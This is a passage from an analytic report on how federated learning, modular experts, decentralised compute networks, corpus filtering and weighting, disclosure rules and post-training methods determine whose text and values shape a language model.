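In each round of federated learning, the coordinator sends every holder a copy of the current model, and each holder trains its copy on its own data and sends back the new parameters. The coordinator averages them and sends out the result for another round. The averaging rule is

*w*(new) = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where *w*₁ is the first holder's set of parameters, *a*₁ is the weight the coordinator gives that holder, and the weights add up to one.

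Suppose three holders have 60, 30 and 10 units of data. If weights follow the volume of data, they are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If every holder counts equally, each weight is 0.33. Now take a single parameter, and suppose that after local training the three copies have the values 2, 4 and 10. Weighting by volume gives

0.60 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.10 × 10 = 3.4,

and equal weighting gives 16 / 3, or about 5.3. The smallest holder's weight more than triples and the largest holder's nearly halves, although nobody's data have changed. The coordinator chooses which rule applies.

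Holders can exploit either rule. If weight depends on data volume, a holder can gain influence by overstating how much data it has, and the coordinator cannot easily check because the data never leave the holder's machines. Equal weighting lets a large holder gain influence by registering as several small ones, so the coordinator must also decide who counts as a separate holder.

A holder with a weight of 0.10 may have more or less than 10% of the influence over the model's values. A model's stances do not change in simple proportion to its parameters, and updates can reinforce or cancel one another. A small holder might largely determine what the model writes on a subject that nobody else's data cover, yet have no visible effect on what it writes about immigration if the other two holders' data both push it in the opposite direction.

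The coordinator also makes several choices that have nothing to do with averaging:

- **The starting model.** If it has already been through pretraining elsewhere, it arrives with values of its own, and Christian and colleagues found such differences slow to train away.
- **The participants.** The coordinator can turn a holder away, or leave its update out of a round.
- **The objective.** Holders train towards whatever goal the coordinator sets, for as many steps as it specifies.
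- **Later tuning.** After the last round the coordinator has the complete model, and can fine-tune it as any other developer would.

The coordinator cannot see the holders' documents. It can ask them to run a quality filter it designed, but it cannot go through their archives and delete what it dislikes. This limits the developer's choice of training data, which no other part of the process does. Whether that limit still affects the finished assistant depends on how much post-training can undo. Under Tapestry, each partner could fine-tune its own version, so there would be no single round of post-training for everyone.

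Few developers have used federated learning for language models. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the overhead of keeping holders synchronised and to a loss of performance. It adds that exchanging updates exposes holders to privacy attacks.

### Separately trained modules

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids the repeated rounds of averaging. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which some parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts. A small component called the router decides which experts process each token. In most such models the developer trains all the experts together on pooled data, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains one expert independently on its own data.

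1. The institute trains a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text, and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains it on the owner's data. The public expert and the rest of the network stay frozen. Since every owner trains beside the same frozen expert, the new experts learn to work with it and, through it, with one another.
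3. The owner also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text its expert suits. The list starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
4. The owner sends the expert and the embedding but not the documents. The institute puts all the embeddings together to form the router. It can then tune the router briefly on public text, which raises the average score slightly.
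5. If an owner withdraws, the institute deletes that owner's expert and embedding. The rest of the model needs no retraining.

When the model runs, the router compares each embedding with the token it is processing, keeps the experts with the highest scores and blends their outputs:

*y* = sum over the chosen experts *i* of softmax(*r*ᵢ · *x*) × *M*ᵢ(*x*),

where *x* represents the token, *r*ᵢ is the embedding of expert *i*, *M*ᵢ(*x*) is that expert's output, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights. A holder's weight in federated averaging is the same for the whole model, whereas here it changes from token to token. An archive of fisheries law could count for a lot when the subject is fishing quotas and for almost nothing otherwise. The router also turns often to the public expert, whatever the subject, so the text that the institute chose keeps some influence throughout.

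The largest version of FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and eight experts, one public and seven from simulated owners. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier way of merging separately trained models. (Shi and colleagues put the improvement over the public model at 41%, but these averages imply about 24%.) In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart can reduce performance, though not prohibitively.

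The institute assembled all seven "closed" collections itself, using material such as academic papers, Reddit posts and news pages from a public web corpus, so the study involved no real data owners. In real use, each owner would choose and filter its own text, which would move those decisions from the developer to the owners. But the study provides no evidence on what owners would choose or how their choices would affect the model's values. Its tasks cover skills such as mathematics, coding and news writing, so they don't show whether an expert trained on a one-sided archive would bias the whole model or only its answers on that archive's subjects.

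The most distinctive feature is that data owners can withdraw their contributions after training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. Ordinary models don't allow this, because training mixes the effects of all the data in the same parameters. However, if a developer fine-tunes the merged model before an owner withdraws, the shared parameters may pick up some of what that owner's expert contributed. And if the developer has published the parameters, everyone who has downloaded them can keep the old version.

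Modules let owners withdraw their data, but they also give the developer more options, because whoever runs the model can switch off a single contributor's expert. Shi and colleagues give a benign example, in which an operator uses toxic text for research on detecting toxicity but leaves it out of a public application. A company could likewise switch off a newspaper archive whose outlook it disliked, without retraining the model, and switch it back on for another customer.

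An expert can also leak some of the text its owner did not share. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and had it continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that limits what anyone can learn about a single record.

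### Training over networks of independent computers

The best-known training runs described as decentralised AI distribute the computing. The choice of data is also distributed only if several parties picked the corpus.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with the hardware could join without approval, but the expected minimum was eight Nvidia B200 chips, far beyond a home computer. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of about 17 per round. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps and then sent a compressed list of the changes. A validator program scored the submissions and selected up to 20 for the round.

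The software then averaged the selected updates with equal weights, and adjusted their sizes so that no participant could dominate by sending an unusually large one. The method is related to federated averaging and applies the rule that every holder counts equally, but the participants were not training on their own data.

The organisers used about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all from DCLM, a filtered web corpus that another research team published in 2024. For the last 14.2 billion tokens, they prepared a mix of instructions, synthetic web text, code, mathematics and ordinary web pages. They stored all the data centrally and assigned each participant a portion.

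The validator also checked that participants trained on their assigned text. It compared how much each update improved the model on that text and on other text, and gave a negative score if the improvement was greater on the other text. Lidin and colleagues designed this check to catch participants who copied one another's work. But a participant who trained on documents of its own choosing would also risk exclusion, so the network's rules keep the choice of data with the organisers.

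The final blend was only 1.3% of the tokens, but it came at the end of pretraining, when the documents that Tice and colleagues added were especially effective. The Covenant team then fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion tokens outside the network, without the participants' involvement.

The second run comes from Pluralis, a venture-funded company. Fortune (2025) explained that most decentralised projects require every computer to hold the whole model, which limits the model's size to what one participant can handle. Pluralis splits the model into stages and gives each device one stage. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* dates the run to May 2026.

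The corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages that the company Hugging Face had prepared and published. Contributors had even less to do with the text than in the Covenant run. Snewin's paper *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes the division of labour in Pluralis's previous run, which used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. "Workers" held the stages of the model and did the calculations, "trainers" directed the flow of data between them, and an "authorizer" decided which devices could take part. People who lend graphics cards to such a network contribute only computation. In September 2026 Pluralis tested a 13-billion-parameter version in which the devices pass results directly to one another. This change decentralises the routing but gives contributors no say over the corpus.

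Even the computing was less dispersed than you might expect from the number of nodes. At one point during the 8.6-billion-parameter run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company operating 92% of the network's computing capacity and contributors the other 8%. The shares may have differed at other times.

A third project, Psyche Consilience, admits only approved participants. According to Lidin and colleagues, it trained a 40-billion-parameter model on the public datasets FineWeb, FineWeb-2 and The Stack v2. All three projects therefore relied mainly on ready-made corpora, and the people who supplied the computing did not supply the text. Ceron and colleagues found similar stances across such corpora, so these models probably have an outlook similar to that of existing models, though none of the three projects reports measuring it.

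These projects do spread the ability to train a model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the comparison.) Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier models trained over the internet, including Consilience, had used about a thousandth of the computing used by the leading centralised ones. Measured by parameters times tokens, Covenant-72B took only about 1.7 times as much computing as Consilience, so it hardly narrows that gap.

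The Covenant team published its models under a permissive licence, so anyone who dislikes the organisers' fine-tuning can fine-tune the base model themselves. This probably spreads control over values more than the network of participants did.

### What holders gain without choosing the corpus

Advocates can reasonably reply that decentralisation should be judged by what it gives the people who supply the text, rather than by who chooses the text. People whose writing is on the web today have usually not agreed to its use in training, cannot take it back and receive nothing for it. A trust could obtain their consent and negotiate for them, and modules would let them leave. In federated learning, a holder that stops taking part at least prevents the coordinator from training further on its data. Holders would benefit in these ways even if they never saw a filter or a fine-tuning example.

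Pluralis wants the participants in a network to own the resulting model collectively, and it names guaranteed access among the benefits. If the owners could also vote on post-training, they would control the stage where a developer has most freedom, but ownership alone does not determine who writes the fine-tuning examples. A July 2026 opinion piece in Fair Observer argues that critics have dropped one technical objection after another as the training runs succeeded. That is a fair answer to people who thought such runs impossible, but it does not address who selects the data, since better networking would let the same organisers train a larger model on the same corpus.

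The map of alternatives by Vance-Law and Bligen gives advocates broader support. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, with case studies by OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI. It finds that the alternatives don't need to match the leading models. A regional archive or a hospital may do well with a smaller model that it governs itself, and people who use that model are not subject to the large developer's choices. For people who stay with a leading assistant, data holders can influence those choices only through what they can demand in return for their data.

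FlexOlmo's results give a rough idea of how unequal that bargaining power could be. Adding all seven closed collections raised the model's mathematics score from 8.2 to 48.5, but its news-writing score only from 76.0 to 80.7. On those figures, the owner of a good mathematics collection could ask a high price for staying in. A news publisher's archive is much more likely to contain stances on immigration or taxation, but the publisher could ask for far less because the model writes news nearly as well without it. Scores on a few tests are a crude measure of commercial value, and a publisher's archive may be worth more for recent facts than for style. Still, the holders with the most leverage over a developer may not be the ones whose text most shapes a model's values. To influence those values, even a holder with leverage would have to use it to negotiate terms on filtering and post-training,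 when it could ask for money instead.

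## Filtering, ranking and mixing the collected text

Before training a model, developers discard most of the text they collect. They then rank what is left and repeat the parts they value most. An archive that has negotiated to have its text collected may therefore end up supplying a large share of the training text, a small share or none.

### The making of Dolma 3

The Allen Institute for AI describes these steps in unusual detail for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train its Olmo 3 model. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), about three-quarters of the final training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from this archive.

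The first filters are fixed rules. A blocklist of web addresses removes spam and adult sites, and other rules drop documents that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves or include common spam phrases. A small program then identifies the language of each document, and only documents with English text remain.

The next step is deduplication. The software deletes exact copies, then near-copies such as the same article with a different header, keeping the most recent version. Finally, it cuts long passages that recur across documents. At least one copy of each text remains, but a news agency story that appeared on hundreds of sites loses the extra weight that repetition would have given it.

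One classifier then assigns each remaining document to one of 24 topics, such as politics, and another scores its quality. Within each topic, the institute ranks the documents by score and divides them into 20 tiers, which gives 480 groups. It then sets how many times the model will train on each group. In one example from the report, the bottom 40% of a topic's text is left out and the top 5% appears seven times.

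| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl collection | 252.6 billion |
| After fixed rules and the English filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final mixture | 3.15 billion |

The final mixture contains about 1.2% as many web documents as the original collection. The true proportion may be lower, because the mixture's count seems to include some documents more than once.

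DCLM, the corpus that the Covenant-72B organisers used, is about as selective. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied DCLM's filters to a random sample of Common Crawl. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, and the full set of rules left 13%. After deduplication and a quality classifier, 2.1% remained. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), on an unrelated model, lists similar steps: rules, classifiers, deduplication, source weights and extra repetition of "high-value" text.

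The English filter probably matters most for the archives that advocates of decentralisation have in mind. A contributor who writes only in Portuguese supplies nothing to Olmo 3's web text, however many pages they publish. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on models that learn from images and text, cites research on a similar filter. Keeping only English examples worsened a model's understanding of other cultures but raised its scores on Western-centred tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have counted the filter as an improvement.

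The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish comparable counts, so nobody outside those companies knows what share of a given source they keep.

### What a quality classifier prefers

A quality classifier learns from two sets of examples. Developers label one set as good and the other as ordinary, and the classifier scores a new document by how closely it resembles the good set. For Dolma 3, the ordinary set was 30 gigabytes of web text. The good set combined four datasets:

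- ELI5, questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations
- WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT
- UltraChat, dialogues generated with ChatGPT
- OpenHermes-2.5, instructions and answers written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-4

A web page therefore scores well if it reads like a clear explanation or a chatbot's answer. The institute did not train the classifier to judge opinions, but style and opinion may be correlated. A calm explanation of carbon taxes would presumably score higher than an angry post from either side, and if one side of a debate writes more such explanations, more of its text will pass the filter.

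Classifiers can also learn preferences that nobody intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that scored shorter texts higher. The bias remained after the researchers removed long documents from the good examples, and disappeared only when they matched the lengths of the good examples to those in the other set. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic corpus whose developers treated curated collections as high quality because their language was more consistent. That choice probably favours edited prose over dialect and informal writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the definition of a quality filter among the places where developers' values can implicitly enter a system.

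There is some evidence that ordinary quality classifiers do not change a corpus's politics much. Ceron and colleagues found similar stances in RefinedWeb, which was built with rules like those above and no quality classifier, and Dolma 3, which was built with one. The comparison is rough because the two corpora also differ in date and sources. A developer could still use a classifier to select for a viewpoint by putting articles with that viewpoint in the good set.

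### From supply to share

Three quantities determine how much of the training mixture comes from a given source: its supply *s*, measured in tokens; its retention rate *r*, the share of that text that survives filtering; and its repetition factor *k*, the number of times the surviving text appears. For source *i*,

share of *i* = *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ*k*ᵢ / (*s*₁*r*₁*k*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂*k*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ*k*ₙ).

Suppose communities A and B each supply 100 million tokens, and the filter keeps 30% of A's text and 10% of B's. That leaves 30 million tokens from A and 10 million from B, so the mixture is 75% A and 25% B. If the developer includes B's text three times, each community contributes 30 million tokens, or half the mixture. Without repetition, B would have to supply 300 million tokens to reach the same share.

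If B does triple its supply, the developer can still cancel the effect by repeating A's text three times, which returns the mixture to 75% and 25%. Contributors control only *s*, while the developer controls *r* and *k*. B's effort therefore moves the mixture but does not narrow the developer's range.

In Dolma 3, the combined effect of filtering and repetition varies greatly between sources. For each source, the table divides the tokens in the final mixture by the tokens left after the rules and deduplication.

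| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Ratio | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic documents | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | 2.56% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 | 0.04% |

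A token from a mathematical page counted for about eight times as much as one from an ordinary web page. Wikipedia's share is tiny, so if it helps explain why models lean left, its influence comes mostly from copies and discussions of its articles elsewhere on the web or from later stages of training.

To choose these weights, the institute trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and tested them on question answering, mathematics and code. It then fitted a regression to predict how any other mixture would score, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted score. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of pages about science and software. When the developers made tests of question answering, mathematics or coding count for more, the best mixture changed to suit those tests. The tests measure knowledge and skills, so the share of political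 writing in Dolma 3 is largely a side effect of choosing text that helps a model with other subjects.

This method also weakens the link between supply and share, because the institute set a target for each web topic before it set the repetition factors. Suppose politics had a target of 2%, and campaigners doubled the number of political pages that passed the filters. The average repetition factor for politics would halve, and its share would stay at 2%. The new pages would displace other political pages, so they could still change the balance of stances within the topic, but only if the quality classifier scored them well. (The institute could rerun the experiments with the new pages, which might change the target.)

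Earlier research cited in *Olmo 3* found that repeating documents more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns, and the institute set a maximum of seven. Two sources with equal shares may therefore have unequal influence if one consists of a few documents repeated often. In an extreme case, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept the best 10% of its Arabic text and repeated it ten times, or kept the best 20% and repeated it five times. Either way, the model trained on as many Arabic tokens as before filtering, but most of the Arabic documents were gone. Repetition cannot restore stances that appeared only in the discarded text, and a developer who wants more variety has to get more varied text from somebody who holds it.

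### Whose text the filters remove

The formula assigns one retention rate to each source, but a filter can also treat groups of people differently within a source. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails. A guardrail is a model that checks a deployed assistant's inputs or outputs and flags any it classes as unsafe.

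Two of the filters are blocklists. Hatebase contains slurs, and the Shutterstock list contains sexual words and was used to filter C4, an older web corpus from Google. The other two are classifiers. The Allen Institute released one with the original Dolma to detect toxic text, and the other, HateBERT, was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. The researchers took about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl, found sentences that mentioned a person's gender or region of origin, and recorded which systems flagged each one.

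| Group mentioned | Shutterstock list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
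| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans more often than mentions of the groups they were compared with. Among the filters, this pattern comes mainly from the Shutterstock list. The Dolma classifier flagged transgender and Central American mentions slightly or much less often than the comparison groups, and Hatebase and HateBERT flagged few sentences about any of them. A developer could remove much of the disparity these filters produce by dropping the Shutterstock list, without adding any text. If the developer kept the list, any added text about transgender people would still have to pass it.

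Stranisci and colleagues say that they calculated these group rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 99.3% for Central Americans would then mean that the Shutterstock list flagged nearly all of those sentences about them, not nearly all sentences about them. The published rates do not quite fit that description, however. The rates for cisgender people add up to only 77% across the four filters, but they would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged at least once. The rates do not show how much of the text about any group the filters keep.

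Two linguistics students who were interns with the research team also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. These percentages may overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample contains more doubtful cases than ordinary web text. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time. Their answers show that human judgment can differ from the software's output, but two people of similar age and education cannot represent the groups whose text might be removed.

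The students' reasons are more relevant to a model's values. They marked 54 sentences for keeping because each expressed a political viewpoint. One was an accusation that the Democratic Party was using asylum as a cover to bring foreigners into the country. All three guardrails flagged this sentence and none of the filters did, so it could have entered a training set and still been blocked in a deployed product. Among sentences that had passed every filter, 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were for politically sensitive topics. The four filters in the audit target slurs, toxicity and sex, and the study did not test whether they remove more text from one political side than the other. It also did not train a model on the filtered text, so it did not measure how filtering affects a model's values.

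### A few models label and write the text

Developers increasingly use language models for work that rules and small classifiers used to do. To prepare academic documents for Dolma 3, the Allen Institute used Google's Gemma 3 to check the first page of each one for sensitive personal information. A smaller Gemma model then identified the type of document, such as a research article or a bank statement. The institute wrote rules for which types to drop, and removed 4.9% of the documents at this stage. This use probably has little effect on political stances. But the method would work just as well with a prompt about bias or harm, and what stayed in would then depend on what the model classified as biased or harmful.

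The quality classifier depends on outside models too, since much of the text it learned to treat as good came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had no part in building Dolma 3, but the way its models answer questions helped determine which web pages Olmo 3 was trained on.

Models also write training text. After the main part of pretraining, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens, about 58% of which came from sources that the institute labels synthetic. Most of this material is mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Some of it is step-by-step reasoning written by other companies' models, including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Training on this reasoning is called distillation, and it may pass on some of those models' values along with their skills.

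Developers often make synthetic training text from contributed text. Olmo 3's training data included 5.9 billion tokens of exercises based on Reddit posts and 3 billion tokens of questions based on Wikipedia. The main part of pretraining contained only 2.5 billion tokens from the Wikipedia and Wikibooks collection, so Olmo 3 was trained on more synthetic text derived from Wikipedia than text from that collection. The thousands of volunteers who argued over the wording of Wikipedia's articles had no say in which facts became questions or how a model phrased the answers.

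The synthetic text makes up about 1% of all the tokens in these two stages and comes near the end. Tice and colleagues found a large effect from synthetic documents that made up no larger a share, but those documents described how AI systems behave, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from algebra problems. Still, a developer that already generates this much text could add material about values at little extra cost.

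Relying on a few models to score text and turn it into exercises limits the effect of a wider supply of text, because those models' preferences affect every archive's contribution. Developers can reduce this influence by using several models or letting each archive choose its own. More of the web's pages also now come from chatbots. Mohri and colleagues used text from before 2023 and expect the proportion of AI-written pages to grow, so even a developer that skipped every filter would collect more text from a few models each year.

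### Whether filters will matter less

Mohri and colleagues provide the best evidence that filtering could become less important. They argue that, with enough computing power, not filtering at all works best. They drew a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and filtered it in five ways, ranging from a single loose rule to the full DCLM process. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted new text.

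For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, filtered text was better in most cases. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, even though the researchers measured success on cleaned and educational text, which might be expected to favour filtering. In another test, they added documents with the words in random order. The larger models eventually did slightly better with most amounts of this scrambled text than without it, apparently because words that belong together still appeared in the same document.

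If this holds at full scale, developers will have one less reason to discard text. The 72% of Common Crawl that the English filter removes would become useful, and contributors in other languages would gain a large share of the training data without negotiating for it.

However, the change is probably some way off. The researchers estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's collection would begin to outperform training on its rule-filtered version at around 10³⁰ calculations. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030. They extrapolated the 10³⁰ figure from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They did not test source weights or post-training, and they expect filters to remain important wherever computing is scarce.

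A more basic problem is that the study measured prediction and test scores but not stances. A large model can learn to ignore random strings because they don't resemble the text it has to predict. An argument against immigration is different because it is one of several competing answers to the same question. Similarly, Mohri and colleagues note that a model will learn a false fact if it reads it often enough, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen. To check whether this was common in Common Crawl, they searched for documents related to test questions in four subjects. Documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. There is no such majority on political questions, and nobody can say which documents are wrong.

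The paper's mathematical appendix shows why more computing would not remove this effect. It models a large, fully trained network as giving each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training examples, weighted by similarity. Suppose half the relevant passages support a policy and half oppose it, all equally similar to the question. If a filter keeps 30% of the supporting passages and 10% of the opposing ones, the probability of a supporting answer rises from 50% to 75%. This is the share formula with stances in place of communities, and it does not include the network's size. Real networks are more complicated, and the researchers devised the mathematical model to explain correct and incorrect answers. But it suggests that filters can still affect a network's values even when they no longer affect its skill.

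More computing power might therefore give a developer less reason to filter, but the developer could still exclude text for legal reasons, to protect its reputation or because it dislikes a viewpoint.

### What outsiders can see and what a state can dictate

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing it a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

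Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for published summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and graded all five against 242 criteria. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The search took place before enforcement began, so it shows only how quickly companies complied without the threat of a fine.

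Even a complete and accurate summary would omit most of what determines a source's share of the training data. The template covers where the data came from, including scraped, licensed, user and synthetic data. Its section on processing covers copyright holders' objections to text mining and the removal of illegal content. A developer could complete these sections without revealing how much of each source it kept, how often it repeated the text or which examples it used to train a quality classifier. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, and a publisher can do that once it knows its site is on the list.

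The rules could also make data trusts less visible. *Just in time*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the template requires less disclosure for licensed data. One of the graded models, from Bria AI, used only licensed data and had relatively little to report. If more text reached developers through licences, the public might learn less about it from these summaries, unless the trusts published the details themselves.

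California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to covering the choices that affect values. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose, and whether they used synthetic data. But in a high-level summary, a company can report that it removed low-quality text without explaining what it counted as low quality.

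While the European and Californian rules let outsiders see some of a developer's choices, China's rules determine some of them. According to Ball and Hackemann, measures from 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". They cite press reports that companies filter out problematic information at the start of training and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, a company must also check a sample from each source, and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. In the share formula, this sets the source's retention rate to zero, so even its legal and harmless text is excluded.

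The Chinese state also affects the supply of training data. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. In 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, where developers around the world share datasets.

China has many AI companies, and each chooses its own sources, classifiers and mixture. But they all apply the same rule on subjects the government censors, and adding more companies or data holders would not change that. The rule's reach seems narrow, because Chinese models still lean centre-left on subjects the government does not censor.

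## Fine-tuning and system prompts

After pretraining, contributors can influence a model only through the example answers and ratings that the developer accepts for post-training. How much these change the model's values depends partly on the training method, because a model learns different things from the same opinions under different methods.

### What each method learns from

SFT makes each example answer more probable by minimising

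loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives the example answer *y* after the question *x*. The model learns to imitate whatever stance the answers take. If 60% of the example answers to a question support a policy and 40% oppose it, the loss is lowest when the model supports the policy with a probability of 60%.

For a pair of chosen and rejected answers, the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

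−log σ( *β* [ log( *p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen) ) − log( *p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected) ) ] ),

where *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, *β* sets the scale and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns only from the differences between the two. Suppose a rater prefers a clear explanation of a carbon tax to a muddled one, and both explanations favour the tax. The model learns to be clear, but the pair gives it no reason to change its stance on the tax.

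Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. It writes several answers to the same question, a reward rule scores them, and the program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. Two take the rewarded stance and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the six about −0.6. If none of the eight takes the rewarded stance, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO can therefore strengthen a stance that a model already takes occasionally,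 but it is bad at introducing one that the model never takes. SFT doesn't have this problem, because it trains the model on answers that someone else has written.

### One base model, two sets of example answers

Bhatia and colleagues tested how much the choice of example answers matters. They fine-tuned four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3, each on two public datasets. The datasets were WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that a language model generated to teach other models to follow instructions. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy their 550 questions.

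The same base model expressed different values depending on the fine-tuning dataset. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's average probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the average probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. The changes also came early in training. With WildChat, the probability of a neutral stance was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps.

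The models had picked up the leaning of their training examples. When the researchers ran the same stance test on the datasets, they classed 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca as supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold a view on immigration, but the example answers contained stances anyway.

WildChat is only partly decentralised, because many people wrote the questions but ChatGPT wrote the answers. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality of models fine-tuned on it probably comes from the tendency of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's underlying model, not to take sides. Fine-tuning on conversations from thousands of users can therefore give a model the caution of one company's product.

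All four models are small and open. For larger, closed models, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which extends their finding from values to safety. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that post-training makes a model's values more concentrated and shifts their centre, in a direction that varies between models. It also finds that values become more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and attributes this to larger-scale pretraining. But OpenAI released GPT-2 without the post-training that later models received, so that comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

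### Why ratings often change little

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two widely used sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). PPO is the usual algorithm in RLHF, and SimPO resembles DPO but needs no frozen copy of the model. The researchers conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no" change in values.

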